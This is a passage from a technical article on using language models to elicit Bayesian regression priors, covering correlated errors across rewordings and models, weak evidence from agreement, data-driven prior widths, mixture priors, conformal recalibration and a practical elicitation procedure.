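Zou and Liu tested which case applies by subtracting the true coefficients from the centres in each reply and correlating the resulting lists of errors. The correlations between rewordings averaged 0.92 to 0.99. Those between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were 0.89 to 0.99, so asking another company's model hardly helped.

A standard formula shows how little averaging can gain from answers like these. If each answer has error variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ answers has error variance

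$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $K = 100$, this is about $0.95v$, so a hundred answers are worth about as much as 1.05 independent ones. (This is a rough translation, because Zou and Liu's correlations run across the coefficients of one problem.)

They also tested the effect of repetition directly, by asking Gemini the same question 20 times.

| Task | Displacement, one reply | Average of 20 | Log pool's coverage, one reply | With 20 |
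|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian housing | 1.15 | 1.16 | 42% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.72 | 76% | 10% |

Averaging 20 replies left the displacement unchanged, whereas it would have divided it by about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ if the errors had been independent. The log pool's intervals should have contained 90% of the true coefficients but ended up containing almost none. When Zou and Liu matched the variance instead, coverage stayed roughly constant.

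On diabetes, where the centres were already fairly good, the log pool predicted better than matching for Claude's replies. The log pool is risky when the centres are bad. On the task with random coefficients, Zou and Liu pooled six replies from the two models and scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The log pool's loss was 0.111 higher than the uninformative prior's with 20 rows of data and 0.138 higher with 100 rows, because the extra rows improved the uninformative prior's predictions but did little for the log pool's. With matched variance, the gap shrank from 0.046 to 0.028.

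Part of the correlation between errors is automatic. Two models that both answer zero for every coefficient make identical errors without sharing any false belief. Averaging does not remove identical errors, whether or not they come from a shared belief. On Californian housing, the errors also correlate for a more specific reason, which is that the models tend to report each feature's effect alone. When Zou and Liu removed this part of the error, the correlations between models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. On the task with random coefficients, the same correction left them at 0.96 or above.

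Models also make some of the same mistakes on ordinary test questions. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, about double the baseline rate or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so combining only the best models may add less independent information than we hope.

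### Why agreement is weak evidence

A model can give nearly the same prior under 100 rewordings and still be far from the correct value. The average squared error across wordings is the variance between them plus the squared error of their mean, and agreement shows only that the first term is small. Wide disagreement does prove that a typical wording has a large error, because the average squared error is at least as large as the variance.

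Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's answers agree but are wrong on hard science questions with four options. Students in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and asked a model each question 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's answers agreed less often and were right slightly more often.

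For 28% of the questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got answers that were consistent and mostly wrong. Only two or three students tested a typical question, but their prompts differed, so a single unlucky wording doesn't explain these errors.

Ding found a positive relationship between agreement and correctness for every model and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. A prior that stays the same across wordings is therefore somewhat more likely to be good than one that keeps changing. But agreement doesn't show how wide the prior should be, so an analyst needs information from outside the model to set its width.

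### Choosing the width from the data

One remedy keeps the stated centres, ignores the stated widths, and picks the width that makes the observed data most probable. In the simple case where the features are uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1, and the noise $\sigma$ is known, the chosen width $\hat\tau$ satisfies

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}(z_j - m_j)^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

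Here $z_j$ is the estimate of coefficient $j$ from the $n$ rows of data alone, $m_j$ is the model's stated centre, and $p$ is the number of coefficients. The formula averages the squared gap between $z_j$ and $m_j$ over the coefficients, then subtracts the part that noise alone would cause.

Suppose that five rows with $\sigma = 1$ give estimates of 2, −1 and 1 in the artificial task. The stated centres for "linear only" were 0.50, −0.32 and 0.56, so the average squared gap between the estimates and the centres is 0.97. Subtracting 0.2 for noise and taking the square root gives $\hat\tau \approx 0.88$, more than seven times the width GPT-3.5-turbo stated for the first coefficient.

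Zou and Liu tested this on the task with random coefficients, using Claude's prior. With 20 rows, Claude's stated widths made the log-loss 0.095 higher than the uninformative prior's, and choosing the widths from the data reduced the difference to 0.023. The size of this reduction depends on which prior is used for comparison. The uninformative prior suits this task well because the random coefficients are centred at zero and mostly smaller than 1. Compared with a prior twice as wide, the stated widths still raised the log-loss, but widths chosen from the data did not measurably raise it.

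The method has two weaknesses. When the centres were good, using Claude's and Gemini's own widths instead of the chosen widths lowered errors by 0.5% to 2.5%. More seriously, the final intervals for the coefficients were still too narrow. With 20 rows, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true coefficients contained between 33% and 71% of them, while the uninformative prior's intervals contained at least 90%. The method is therefore better suited to making predictions than to reporting how certain a coefficient is.

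It needs rows where the target is known, and the smallest samples in these tests had 20 rows. With only a few rows, noise can make the gap look small, and the formula may even return a width of zero.

### Mixing with an uninformative prior

An analyst can also hedge by combining the model's prior with an uninformative one and letting the data decide between them. If the model's prior starts with weight $w$, then after data $D$ its weight is

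$$w' = \frac{w\,p(D \mid \text{model's prior})}{w\,p(D \mid \text{model's prior}) + (1-w)\,p(D \mid \text{uninformative prior})}.$$

The ratio of the two probabilities of the data is called the Bayes factor, and Capstick and colleagues recommend it for choosing between the priors of different language models.

This example uses the prior with matched variance for the first coefficient under "linear only", with equal weight on GPT-3.5-turbo's prior and the uninformative prior. Five measurements that average 2 are about 11 times as probable under the uninformative prior as under GPT-3.5-turbo's, so the weight on GPT-3.5-turbo's prior falls from 50% to 8%. The table compares the resulting estimate with those from the other methods.

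| Prior for the first coefficient | Estimate after five measurements that average 2 |
|---|---|
| Log pool | 0.50 |
| Matched mean and variance | 0.69 |
| Matched prior mixed with the uninformative one | 1.59 |
| Stated centre, width chosen from the data | 1.69 |
| Uninformative | 1.67 |

With a centre this poor, both remedies mostly recover what the analyst would have had without asking a model.

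On the task with random coefficients, a mixture of this kind reduced the extra log-loss further, to 0.010. Zou and Liu then tested it on 20 public datasets, with 20 and 50 rows of each, for a total of 40 cases. They measured relative regret, which is how much higher the error was, in relative terms, than the error of the best available option in hindsight. The mixture's regret never exceeded 7.5%, while a rule that either accepted or rejected the model's prior outright reached 13.9%.

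This comparison leaves out classical priors that learn their width from the data. On an air quality dataset, the mixture had no regret by this measure, but its error was about 4% higher than the best classical prior's. So the 7.5% is a limit on the loss from trusting the model too much or too little, not evidence that consulting the model was worthwhile.

The mixture needs the same kind of data as the previous method, and enough of it to tell the two parts apart. On the task with random coefficients, the mixture still gave Claude's misleading prior a weight of about 54% with samples of this size.

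### Recalibrating intervals on questions with known answers

If the analyst has similar questions whose answers are known, conformal prediction can correct the intervals. Hobor and colleagues applied it to their models' 95% intervals, which had contained the truth less than half the time. For each question $i$ with a known answer $y_i$, they divided the model's error by the full width of its interval:

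$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat y_i|}{u_i - l_i},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the model's estimate and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of its interval. With $n$ such questions, they took the score with rank $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, when sorted from smallest to largest. If this score is $q$, the new interval for any further question runs from $\hat y - q(u-l)$ to $\hat y + q(u-l)$.

Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest. Coverage rose close to 95% for most models and subjects, with values of $q$ typically between 2 and 5. By their formula, these values make the intervals four to ten times as wide, because each side extends $q$ times the original full width from the estimate, though they describe the intervals as two to five times as wide. For example, when $q = 2$, an interval from 28% to 32% around an estimate of 30% becomes 22% to 38%.

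They recommend at least 15 known answers for each combination of model and subject, but their formula needs at least 19 to produce 95% intervals. With fewer, the required score would rank above the largest one available. With 19 to 38 answers, the formula always selects the largest score, so one bad miss determines the width of every interval in the group.

The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions. This makes the method hard to apply to a regression prior. An analyst can look up the true percentage of people with diabetes, but true coefficients are never observed, and one dataset supplies only a handful of estimates. Someone who regularly builds models for similar datasets could calibrate with coefficients estimated from earlier, larger datasets.

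Recalibration can be combined with averaging. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple-choice questions, producing sets of options that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Averaging each option's score over several paraphrases made the sets more stable when the wording changed. Their coverage of the right answer came from the labelled calibration questions, and most of the reduction in set size came from a small classifier trained on further labelled examples.

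### A procedure for eliciting a prior today

These steps are for a linear model with up to about ten named features, the setting of most of the tests.

1. Choose a large model. Hobor and colleagues found that medium reasoning effort was enough. Give the features and the target meaningful names, and state their units.
2. Ask again with the names removed. If the two priors look alike, the model isn't using any knowledge of the features, so use an uninformative prior instead.
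3. Collect answers to between 10 and 20 rewordings, after checking that none of them changes a fact or loses a minus sign. If the sign of a coefficient varies between the answers, set its centre to 0 and its width to 1.
4. Combine the answers by matching the mean and total variance. Do not multiply the densities, even if the answers come from different companies' models.
5. With 20 or more rows of data, mix the result with an uninformative prior. With fewer, keep the stated centres but use a width of 1. In the simple case with uncorrelated features, this beats the uninformative prior for any coefficient whose stated centre is closer to the truth than zero is.
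6. Use an uninformative prior for any feature where a prejudiced association could do harm, as Capstick and colleagues suggest. A check against the data won't catch a prejudice that the data share.
7. Compare the predictions on held-out rows with those from a classical prior that learns its width from the data, and drop the model's prior if it does no better. When Zou and Liu made this comparison on 18 public problems with 20 rows each, the stated centres clearly helped on six, made little difference on eight and raised the error by more than 5% on four.
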